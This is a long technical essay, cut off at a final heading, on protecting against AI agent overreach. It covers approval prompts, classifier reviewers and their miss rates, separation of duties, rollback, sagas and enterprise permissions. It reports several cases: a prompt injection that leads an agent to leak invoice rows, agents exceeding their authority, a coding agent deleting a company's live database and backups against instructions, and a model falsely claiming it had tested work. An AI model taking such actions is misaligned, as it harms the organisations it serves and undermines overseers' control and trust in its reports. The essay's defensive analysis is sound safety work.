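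Some people put off decisions when asked to set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) put 113 people without software backgrounds through a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had requested. Before the day began, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day.

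The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants with the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved every action separately. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked.

### What an approver needs

A person can meaningfully approve an action only if they see the exact action and its arguments, have the time and competence to judge it, and get a description that the agent can't distort. Many approval prompts don't meet these conditions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

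An approver can't always tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and compile a program again. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the approver sees the same command whether it will delete the build files or the source code and its whole history.

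The danger may also lie in a step before the one a person is asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

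They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
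| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, the prompt showed the approver that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Software outside the agent recorded each call and tracked which files came from which, so this information didn't depend on what the agent reported.

More information clearly helped, though the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They had good reason to be alert because half of the requests were unsafe, whereas a clerk at the payments company might see one forged invoice in several hundred.

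For the forged invoice, a prompt that asks "Pay €2,500 to this supplier?" is close to useless. The software could write a better one from the company's own records:

```
Pay €2,500 to a registered supplier?

Account on the invoice:    ends in 4417, never used before
Account in the register:   ends in 0923, paid 31 times
Source of the new number:  an email received on Tuesday
```

A clerk can judge this prompt and can call the supplier on the number already on file, but probably couldn't judge a script the agent wants to run, no matter how much time the company allowed.

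An approval must also cover only what the approver saw. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system whose early version let an agent change a file after it was approved and then run the changed version. Jing fixed this by making each approval valid for one use, and only for the exact contents that the gate had checked.

### What happens after fifty prompts

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. Past some point, asking more often lets more harm through, because reviewers tire and each extra question makes them a little more likely to approve without looking. The second safeguard may therefore be less safe, though most people would call it safer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites similar findings that people notice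 security warnings less after seeing them repeatedly.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans they see. The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The comparison with plans isn't quite fair either, because a user may reject a plan out of preference for a different design, and few users have such preferences about routine commands like listing a folder.

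Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm because it never ran.

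Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Claude Code's classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer on a real project, since nothing of theirs was at risk. They may also have assumed that a test environment couldn't be harmed. The figure for attentive owners of valuable systems is probably higher than 13.6%, but low stakes alone would not easily explain the decline during long sessions.

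Yan's participants did much better. The published figures imply that those asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. But they saw only 18 actions, more than a third of which should have been refused, and the prompts described each action in everyday terms. People seem to review reasonably well when prompts are few and clear, and when many of the actions should be refused.

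Anthropic also studied real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change to local files, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Unrequested harm of 7 or more occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

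This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions among the classifier's users, the 2.4% would look better than it should.

Anthropic published all these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and it has an interest in them because fewer interruptions make its agents more useful. It reports that business customers who use the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

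### Replacing the person with a model

Anthropic calls the arrangement auto mode. An action goes through these steps:

1. The software applies the user's and the company's fixed rules. It ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. It allows most actions that only read data, and most edits inside the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which makes a quick decision and reasons at greater length only if its first answer is to block.
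4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software starts asking the user again.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would previously have interrupted someone to ask for approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found another way to proceed in four cases and asked the user in three.

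But a classifier is also a language model, and its decision to block is a learned judgement much like a refusal. If the company assumes that the agent's judgement will sometimes fail, it has to assume the same about the classifier's. The published miss rates bear this out:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
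| Claude Code, earlier version | 52 actions in which Anthropic's own agents had gone too far | 17% |
| Claude Code, earlier version | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, after improvements | Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections of three serious kinds | 0.7% |

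The 17% miss rate may be the most relevant figure, because it comes from actions that agents actually attempted. With only 52 cases, though, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Current versions require the user to name both the action and its target, and one approval normally covers one action.

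Vague requests are harder still. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues, who deliberately left the target or scope of each task unclear. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%). Some were file edits that never reach the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among the kinds of action it reviews.

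A classifier can also block legitimate work. Anthropic's quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions in an internal sample. The slower second check cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. A company whose agent can do more serious damage might prefer the stricter setting.

### How independent the second model is

Two imperfect judges can still be much safer than one. The chance that a harmful action gets through is

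P(agent attempts it) × P(classifier misses it, given that the agent attempted it).

Suppose the agent follows 0.2% of injected instructions and the classifier misses 11% of harmful actions. If the two fail independently, about one attack in 4,500 succeeds. If the classifier misses every attack that works on the agent, one in 500 succeeds, the same rate as without the classifier.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that even a person and a classifier tend to miss some of the same commands, presumably because those commands look harmless to both. The testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (5%). If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect the testers to have stopped about 16 of those 116.

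To make the classifier's errors less like the agent's, the classifier shouldn't read the agent's arguments for its own action, because a persuasive agent could get it to approve something it should block. The classifier should also see as little text from strangers as possible, and the agent must have no way to change the classifier's rules or verdict. Anthropic removes both the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input, and found that including them made the classifier worse at catching agents that went too far.

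Ideally the two models would also come from different developers. Claude Code's classifier is normally another Claude model, so it and the agent may have learned some of the same mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues say that separating the reviewer from the main agent helps in Codex because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle. But they warn that their reviewer offers no guarantee and doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions behind harmless-looking requests.

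A classifier may benefit more from having its own evidence than from being built by a different developer. Wu and Chen's system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records what changed. A model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the software keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for also destroyed a protected file. With Claude Code's usual classifier design, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% with Caper. Caper wrongly blocked 2% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. The test ran both designs on models from other companies, so it is better evidence for the value of seeing effects than for how Anthropic's product performs. A trial run suits file changes much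 better than payments, because a sandbox can't reverse a transfer.

A classifier that sees only the clerk's request and the payments agent's proposed `pay` call doesn't have enough information to catch the forged invoice. But checking the account number against the register requires no judgement.

A company that distrusts refusals can therefore still use a second model, as long as it treats the model as a way to make harm less likely. The company shouldn't give the agent permission to send €900,000 because the second model would probably block a harmful transfer. The same applies to a human approver, who may well be less reliable than the model, based on Anthropic's figures.

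### Separation of duties

Accountants have long followed the principle that whoever proposes a payment should not also approve it. This separation of duties protects a company from dishonest employees and catches honest mistakes. An agent that decides whether its own action needs approval, and whether it has that approval, is both proposing and approving the action.

Jing instructed three leading models to obtain explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them decide what to do with a series of commands. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous ones. This figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that nobody except the agent is there to answer. The figure would be lower with an attentive user, but the assumption is reasonable for an agent working alone overnight. One model treated the words "please execute this" as sufficient approval.

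Jing's own system divides the work among four roles:

1. A planner, the agent's model, proposes an action.
2. A policy gate, which is ordinary software, allows it, denies it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the answer is no.
3. An executor checks that the approval is genuine, unused and for exactly this action, and then carries it out.
4. An auditor reviews the records afterwards.

The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the records. Without these protections, 98.3% of 117 disguised harmful commands succeeded. A simple gate that checked commands against rules reduced the success rate to 43.6%, the four roles together reduced it to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. The sandbox accounted for 23 percentage points of the reduction, so separation of duties explains only part of it.

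The protected system also refused six of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). All six refusals came from the sandbox, whose boundaries didn't quite match the gate's rules. The 7.7% attack success rate comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing actually ran 66 of the attacks, five succeeded (7.6%), but they weren't the ones the simulation had predicted. No human approvers took part, so the results reflect the gate's fixed rules and don't measure how well people would respond to approval requests.

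Separating the proposer from the approver doesn't work if the proposer can get access to the approver's controls. A person can't easily approve their own request, but an agent can ask another agent to approve its request, and the second may agree. The payments agent should therefore have no access to the clerk's account in the approval system, and no other agent should be able to approve on the clerk's behalf.

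### Which payments need a person

To work out how many approval requests different rules would create, we need a few more invented facts about the company. Of its 40 weekly invoices, ten are fixed monthly bills, four are for more than €5,000, and two match no open order. The agent tries to answer five supplier emails a week and delete one duplicate record a month. The register lists 128 suppliers, and each changes banks about once every five years.

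| When the software asks | Prompts in a normal week |
|---|---|
| Before every tool call | 81 |
| Before every payment | 40 |
| If the supplier received the same amount in the past 45 days | 10 |
| Before every email to an outsider | 5 |
| Before payments above €5,000 | 4 |
| If an invoice matches no open order | 2 |
| Once, about the whole list of payments | 1 |
| Before a change to a supplier's bank details | 0.5 |
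| Before a deletion | 0.25 |

Asking about everything wastes the clerk's attention. Hossain's volunteers spent 16 seconds on the simplest prompts, and at that rate 81 prompts would take 22 minutes a week. If the prompts covered only the 40 payments, the clerk could spend 33 seconds on each in the same time and have a much better description of it, though nearly every answer would be "yes" either way.

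The rule about repeated amounts would catch a reminder that the agent mistakes for a new bill. But it would also stop every fixed monthly bill, and the clerk would soon start approving those prompts without reading them. Comparing invoice numbers would catch most duplicates with far fewer prompts, if the software reads the numbers reliably.

Of the actions on the list, changing a supplier's bank details most needs human approval. It is rare, a mistake could redirect every later payment to that supplier, and a person can phone the supplier and learn something the agent can't. If fraudsters try this five times a year, a clerk who sees 2,080 payment prompts would find one forgery in every 416. Among about 31 requests to change bank details, one in six would be fraudulent, so the approver would find fraud often enough to have a reason to keep looking.

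Someone other than the clerk, perhaps the finance director, should make that decision and change the register directly. The `pay` tool can then keep blocking every unregistered account. If the company replaced that block with an approval prompt, a tired clerk could approve the forged invoice, and the company would be less safe than it was under the original policy.

Invoices without an order also need a person's approval, because only someone in the company knows whether anyone ordered the goods. So do emails to suppliers, which the policy currently forbids. The clerk can read a short reply in a few seconds. The software should still refuse to send the ledger, even if the clerk approves it. Anthropic takes a similar approach in Claude Code, where the classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outsider.

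Asking the clerk to approve the whole list at once takes little time and gives them a chance to notice an odd total or a missing supplier. But they could easily overlook one wrong line among 40, so the software should put first-time suppliers and unusual amounts at the top.

Together these four rules would create eight or nine prompts a week. Payments above €5,000 don't need their own approval step if they match an order and go to a registered account. Deletions can stay blocked, since a person can remove one duplicate a month by hand. The agent would make most of its payments without asking about each one. A few would still be wrong, but the company can usually get money back from a supplier it knows.

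## Reversible actions and recovery

When the company asks a supplier to return an overpayment, it is repairing a mistake that its rules and approvals failed to prevent. Whether the company can repair a mistake depends on the kind of action that caused it. An action is reversible if the company can restore the earlier state. It is compensable if a second action can offset the first, as a refund does, though the company may lose time or pay a fee. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

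*Revisable by Design* (2026) puts the definition of a reversible action formally. If action *a* changes the state *s*, it is reversible when some other action *a*⁻¹ gives

*a*⁻¹(*a*(*s*)) = *s*.

For a compensable action, the result only has to be close enough to *s* for the people who must live with it.

### What decides the class

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, whoever wants to undo the action has the authority to write that state back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

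A single payment can move through all three classes. Until the bank sends the money, the company can cancel the payment. Once the money reaches a regular supplier, the company depends on the supplier to refund it. If a fraudster has withdrawn the money, it is probably gone. Whether a deleted record can be recovered depends more on who holds the backup.

| Tool | Class | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
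| `read_inbox`, `read_file`, `lookup_supplier` | Nothing to undo | Whether the agent later discloses what it has read |
| `pay` | Reversible at first, then compensable or irreversible | Whether the money has left, and who has it |
| `send_email` | Irreversible | The recipient can read and copy the message at once |
| `delete_record` | Reversible or irreversible | Whether there is a current backup that the agent can't delete |

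Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels like these for 536 real tools. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. The labels are quite uncertain, though. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were stricter.

A tool's name is often not enough to determine whether its action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to unsaved text when an agent closes a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored the contents of a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers.

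### Undo instead of checking in advance

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for giving language-model agents an undo function. They argue that people usually find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it. The agent therefore acts first, and a person then keeps or reverses the result. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email, GoEX instead limits the agent's access.

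GoEX can undo an action in two ways. In reversal, a model writes an undo command for each action. In versioning, the software saves the earlier state, using a database transaction or Git, and restores it on request. Versioning is more reliable but uses more resources. Reversal depends on the model writing the right command, so for files and databases GoEX first tests the action and its undo command in an isolated container.

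For web services, GoEX records whether each undo command worked and uses that record next time. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once". One failed undo is acceptable for a chat message but not for a transfer of €900,000. Developers who need more certainty can supply the undo commands themselves.

Patil and colleagues give no recovery rates. Papers on several later systems do, but rollback is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found any form of it in only 27 of 435 works.

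### Holding an action back

An action is easiest to undo before it takes effect. An agent can write an email as a draft and leave a person to send it. Some services offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. Both methods need a person's approval, so they have the same weaknesses as other approval prompts.

With delayed execution, the action goes ahead unless somebody says no. The company could change `pay` so that it works like this:

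1. The software checks the call against the existing rules and counts the amount towards the weekly limit straight away.
2. It puts the payment in a queue for 24 hours and tells the model that the payment is waiting, so that the model doesn't report it as made.
3. It sends the clerk a list of waiting payments, taken from the queue itself and not from the agent's summary. The clerk can cancel any of them.
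4. When the time is up, it checks the rules again, in case the register or the invoice has changed, and sends the money. The agent can't shorten the wait.

The delay before a payment leaves should exclude weekends, because otherwise a payment the agent makes on Friday evening would go out before anyone had seen it. The delay causes little other trouble, since few suppliers mind being paid a day later and a person can release an urgent payment early.

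The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the chance of noticing is 10% each day, a one-day queue would catch only 10% of wrong payments, while a 30-day queue would catch 96%. Suppliers won't wait 30 days, so the company has to raise the daily chance instead, for example by having ordinary software compare the queue with earlier payments every night.

Some mistakes take longer to surface than a queue can reasonably delay an action. If a fraudster persuades someone to change a supplier's bank details in the register, the real supplier will complain when its money is overdue, perhaps weeks after the payment has gone out.

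The agent's own report can't be relied on to reveal a problem either. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, lists examples of the model's shortcomings. In one, the model reported a software release as healthy without checking enough. In another, it said it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't.

### Deleting without destroying

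Soft deletion hides data and postpones erasing it. The payments policy blocks `delete_record` completely, but the company could let the agent remove duplicates if the tool moved records to an archive.

When the agent calls the new `delete_record`, the software archives the entry, which hides it from everyday lists but keeps its contents, along with the time and reason for the deletion. The agent can restore an entry, but it has no tool for emptying the archive. A separate program with its own login erases entries after 90 days. Auditors still see archived entries in their reports, so the agent can't use the archive to conceal a fraud. The company should also cap the number of entries the agent can archive in a week, because hiding every record at once would stop the accounts department from working, even if someone could restore them all.

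The separate login matters most, as PocketOS discovered in April 2026. The company makes software for car rental businesses and was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent met a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held both the live database and its backups. The founder, quoted in the AI Incident Database (2026), said that one request deleted everything in nine seconds.

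The agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless a user explicitly asked for them. It ignored those instructions, and its permissions did not prevent it from doing so. The backups did not help because the agent could delete them with the same request.

Railway at first seemed unable to recover PocketOS's data, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that it restored the data and then widened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Presumably Railway still had a copy that the agent's request hadn't reached, and the earlier policy hadn't covered this kind of request. PocketOS was lucky, since its own backups had failed. Recovery was also slow, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

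Anthropic's system card acknowledges that Mythos 5, a newer model, "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internals indicates that the model is aware these actions are transgressive as it takes them. If that is right, an instruction explaining that deletion is forbidden may add little to what the model already knows.

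### Snapshots

A snapshot is a record of a system's whole state at one moment. The software takes one before the agent attempts a risky step and restores it if the step goes wrong. Snapshots are now fast enough to take often. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports 10 to 100 milliseconds for a snapshot of a file system and up to a second to restore it. A snapshot of a small virtual machine takes between 0.2 and 2 seconds.

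Undoing an agent's actions completely is harder than undoing them quickly. Many coding agents use Git to return to an earlier version, which undoes edits to files but leaves running programs as they were. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery by having an agent take a bad step, undoing it, and checking whether the task could continue. After a Git restore, the task could not continue in any of 15 trials, and typically 73 differences remained in the files. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials, and the paper's own system succeeded in all of them.

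After a rollback, the agent's memory has to match the restored environment, or the agent will rely on work that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns the conversation and the environment to the same checkpoint.

Restoring an agent doesn't undo its effects on the outside world, however. Suppose the payments agent pays all 40 invoices on Monday, and on Tuesday the company restores Sunday's copy of the accounts. The accounts now show 40 unpaid invoices, so the agent starts paying them again. The weekly limit would stop it after about eight, but only if the company kept the running total outside the restored accounts. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes a separate log of irreversible calls. If the restored agent repeats a call, the software returns the recorded answer instead of carrying it out again. A language model judges whether the new call is equivalent to a recorded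 one, so this step can fail as well.

Restoring a snapshot can also erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a colleague edit it afterwards, and then restored the original. This erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases. Removing only the agent's change kept the colleague's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

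### Transactions with compensating actions

A database can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. But an agent's task often involves services that don't share a database. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed handling long tasks of this kind with a saga, in which every step has a compensating action.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply the idea to agents. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't book a car:

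1. The software has logged each tool call and its result, including the confirmation numbers.
2. It retries the car booking if the fault looks temporary, and then looks for an alternative.
3. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log, cancelling the hotel and then the flight.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent doesn't carry on as if the trip were booked.

RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. That is correct for looking up a supplier but badly wrong for sending an email. Waghmare and Sufi take the safer approach of treating an unknown tool as irreversible.

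*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays irreversible steps. In its travel example, the software makes bookings immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email in a queue until every booking has succeeded. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, goes further by applying file changes to a shadow copy, holding outgoing messages in an outbox, and checking the whole task before it releases anything.

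| System | Test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | Book three flights, with the third rigged to fail | Succeeded in 2 of 3 runs, against 0 of 3 for an ordinary agent | 189,000 tokens |
| Atomix | 30 retail tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call | Completed 57% cleanly, against 0 to 7% for six alternatives and 53% for a seventh | Microseconds of overhead |
| Cordon | Undo a bad step and resume the task, 15 trials | Succeeded in all 15 | 4 milliseconds for each rollback |

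These are small tests, and the RAC result is especially fragile. When Perera and colleagues repeated the booking task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three times.

Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work can recover a failed task almost as well as Atomix, but it can't recall an email that has been sent. In a separate test, Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that this depends on somebody having already classed email as irreversible.

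In another test, Cordon also stopped all 45 harmful workflows before they took effect, while simpler defences stopped 14. But Chen and colleagues built those workflows around risks that Cordon was designed to check, so it would probably do less well against other risks. The extra checking had little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agent completed on two standard benchmarks. The risky workflows took 23% longer when a person approved everything, including the wait for approval.

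Compensating actions need their own limits. Perera and colleagues repaired the published code of SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a model plans the recovery, and compared it with RAC. On one task, with the usual limits removed, SagaLLM kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. A payments agent with no limit on refund requests might annoy all of the company's suppliers.

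### When the agent does the repairs

Without such a system, the model has to infer what went wrong. Suppose the bank makes a transfer but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The model receives an error and tries again, and the company pays twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested lost confirmations on 12 tasks, including a wire transfer. Two small open models completed 83.5% of their runs when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 46.7% of the same runs when a confirmation was lost. Simple retries caused a duplicate in 53% of trials. Newer commercial models weren't obviously better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in about 21% of the runs they could otherwise complete.

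The standard solution is an idempotency key, a code that identifies one operation. If a service receives the same key twice, it carries out the operation only once. When Sah and colleagues gave this feature to the services in all 12 tasks, the two commercial models recovered 97% of the time, with no duplicate operations.

Idempotency keys don't help with every kind of bad repair. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines recorded runs in which an agent's code failed halfway, after some of its changes had taken effect. In 30 of 143 cases, the agent's attempt to continue did further harm, which remained at the end of all 30 runs. In 20 of them, the agent repeated something it had already done. In the other 10, it deleted the user's data or made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Weighting the sample to match the full set of runs gives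 a harm rate of about 25%. Most of the cases came from a simulated shopping application, and several of the models are old, so the rate for a current payments agent could be quite different.

Who creates the key also matters. In a 17-case pilot, Trofimov and Novikov let the model supply the keys, but harm didn't noticeably fall because the model gave the repeated operation a new key. They also considered deriving keys from the content of each call. Such keys would have matched every harmful change in about half of the 30 bad recoveries, but they would also have matched legitimate repeats.

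The payments company's fixed monthly bills are legitimate repeats of this kind, so its software should build the key from the supplier and the invoice number.

### Information that has left the company

None of these techniques can make the supplier ledger secret again once a stranger has read it. The company could warn its 128 suppliers to expect forged invoices, which would reduce the later harm, but the stranger would still know their bank details and payment history. A leaked password is easier to recover from because the company can replace it.

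The company can let the agent archive records and queue routine payments without asking, because somebody can usually correct those mistakes. It should keep the ban on sending the ledger outside the company, however long it holds outgoing email. Holding email for a day would give someone a chance to stop the leak, but a busy clerk might not open the attachment.

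## Permissions in enterprise deployments

The company in the example writes all its own rules. A real company usually buys its agent, tools and login system from different suppliers, and each supplier decides part of what the agent may do. The agent's permissions also depend heavily on which account it logs in with.

### Whose account the agent uses

An agent can have its own identity or borrow the rights of the user who gives it a task. It can also use a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person and which several programs may share.

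| Account | Whose rights apply | What the database's log shows | How to withdraw the rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | The agent's | This agent | Disable the identity |
| A borrowed user session | The user's, as far as the session allows | The user, and the agent too if the token names both | End the session or withdraw consent |
| A shared service account | Whatever all the programs that share it need | Only the account | Change the password, which also stops the other programs |

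The shared account is the loosest arrangement. RK explains in *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (2026) that broad keys and service accounts are the fastest way for developers to get a demonstration working, and that the same access may then go live with the product.

A borrowed session keeps the agent within the user's rights, but the agent can't work at night, when nobody is logged in.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID supports both of the safer arrangements. It is part of Entra ID, a directory service that companies use to manage staff logins. Microsoft distinguishes attended agents, which act with a user's delegated rights, from unattended ones, which act on their own authority. Either way, the agent has its own directory entry, and the company can also record a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent.

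An agent's identity has permissions but no password or key. The credentials belong to a blueprint, a template for all agents of one kind. In Microsoft's example, five sales teams each have a sales assistant, and an administrator can disable all five assistants in one step because they share a blueprint. But Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out that if someone steals the blueprint's credentials, this may affect every agent created from it.

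### One request from the clerk to the database

Suppose the clerk asks the payments agent which bank account the company has on file for a supplier. The `lookup_supplier` tool reaches the supplier database through a connector, a small server that turns tool calls into database queries. The table shows the checks on this request if the company uses Entra and the connector follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. The first four steps follow Microsoft's *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents*.

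| Step | Credential | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The clerk signs in to a chat application | The clerk's login | Entra, which issues a token that only this kind of agent should accept |
| 2. The application sends the request to the agent | The clerk's token | The agent's software, which confirms that the token is genuine and reads the user's name from it |
| 3. The software asks to act as the agent | The blueprint's own credential | Entra, which issues an exchange token |
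| 4. The agent asks for access to the connector | The exchange token and the clerk's token together | Entra, which issues a token naming both the clerk and the agent if someone has approved this access |
| 5. The agent calls the connector | The token from step 4 | The connector, which confirms that Entra issued the token for it and that the token covers this operation |
| 6. The connector queries the database | Either another token for the clerk or the connector's own account | The database, which applies the rights of whichever account it sees |

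The model takes no part in these checks, so no hidden instruction can talk it into approving a bad token.

The last step, between the connector and the database, is the weakest. MCP forbids the connector to pass on the token it received, but *OAuth in MCP* (2026) points out that the standard lets whoever builds the connector decide what to do instead. The connector could obtain another token on the clerk's behalf. Logging in with a service account is easier, but then the database will answer any query the connector sends, including ones the clerk has no right to make. This makes the connector a confused deputy, even though the company did everything correctly up to that point.

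Approval in step 4 can also cover more agents than it appears to. Under Microsoft's guide, users can consent for themselves, or an administrator can approve permissions on the blueprint, and every agent created from that blueprint inherits them. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an AI-written summary of an August change to Microsoft's documentation, reports that agent identities can no longer use consent prompts and must inherit their delegated permissions. If that is right, users will see fewer prompts, but an administrator will have to find one set of permissions that suits all five sales teams.

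None of these checks would catch the forged invoice. If the agent called `pay` with the fraudster's account number, every token would be valid, because the clerk is allowed to make payments and the agent is allowed to make them for the clerk.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), whose current version dates from 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional, so a connector can comply with the standard without checking authorisation. Connectors that run over the web should follow its authorisation rules. Those that run as local programs on the user's machine should instead take their credentials from the environment, which is the set of settings the operating system gives a program when it starts.

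A connector that uses authorisation must accept only tokens issued for it and must not forward any others. This limits the damage if a connector is hostile, because the tokens it collects won't work at other connectors that follow the rule.

Permissions can grow during a task:

1. The agent's software should begin by requesting only the scopes it needs.
2. If the agent then attempts something its token doesn't cover, the connector should refuse and list the scopes required.
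3. The software requests a new token with those scopes and every scope it has requested before.

The third step keeps a long task from losing access halfway through. But it also lets permissions accumulate unless the company ends the session or lets the approval expire. This MCP flow has no procedure for giving scopes back.

The wording is stricter about tokens than about privilege. A connector "must" reject another connector's token, but the software only "should" request the fewest scopes. A developer could define a single scope that covers every operation, and the agent would then have to request access to all the operations to perform any one of them.

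*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July changes as clarifications of long-established practice. For example, when an approval response names the authority that issued it, the agent's software must now check that name so that it doesn't confuse two authorities. Tabata concludes that companies can extend their existing login systems and don't need a new kind. This helps administrators, but MCP also inherits the limits of OAuth scopes.

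### Checking the call as well as the caller

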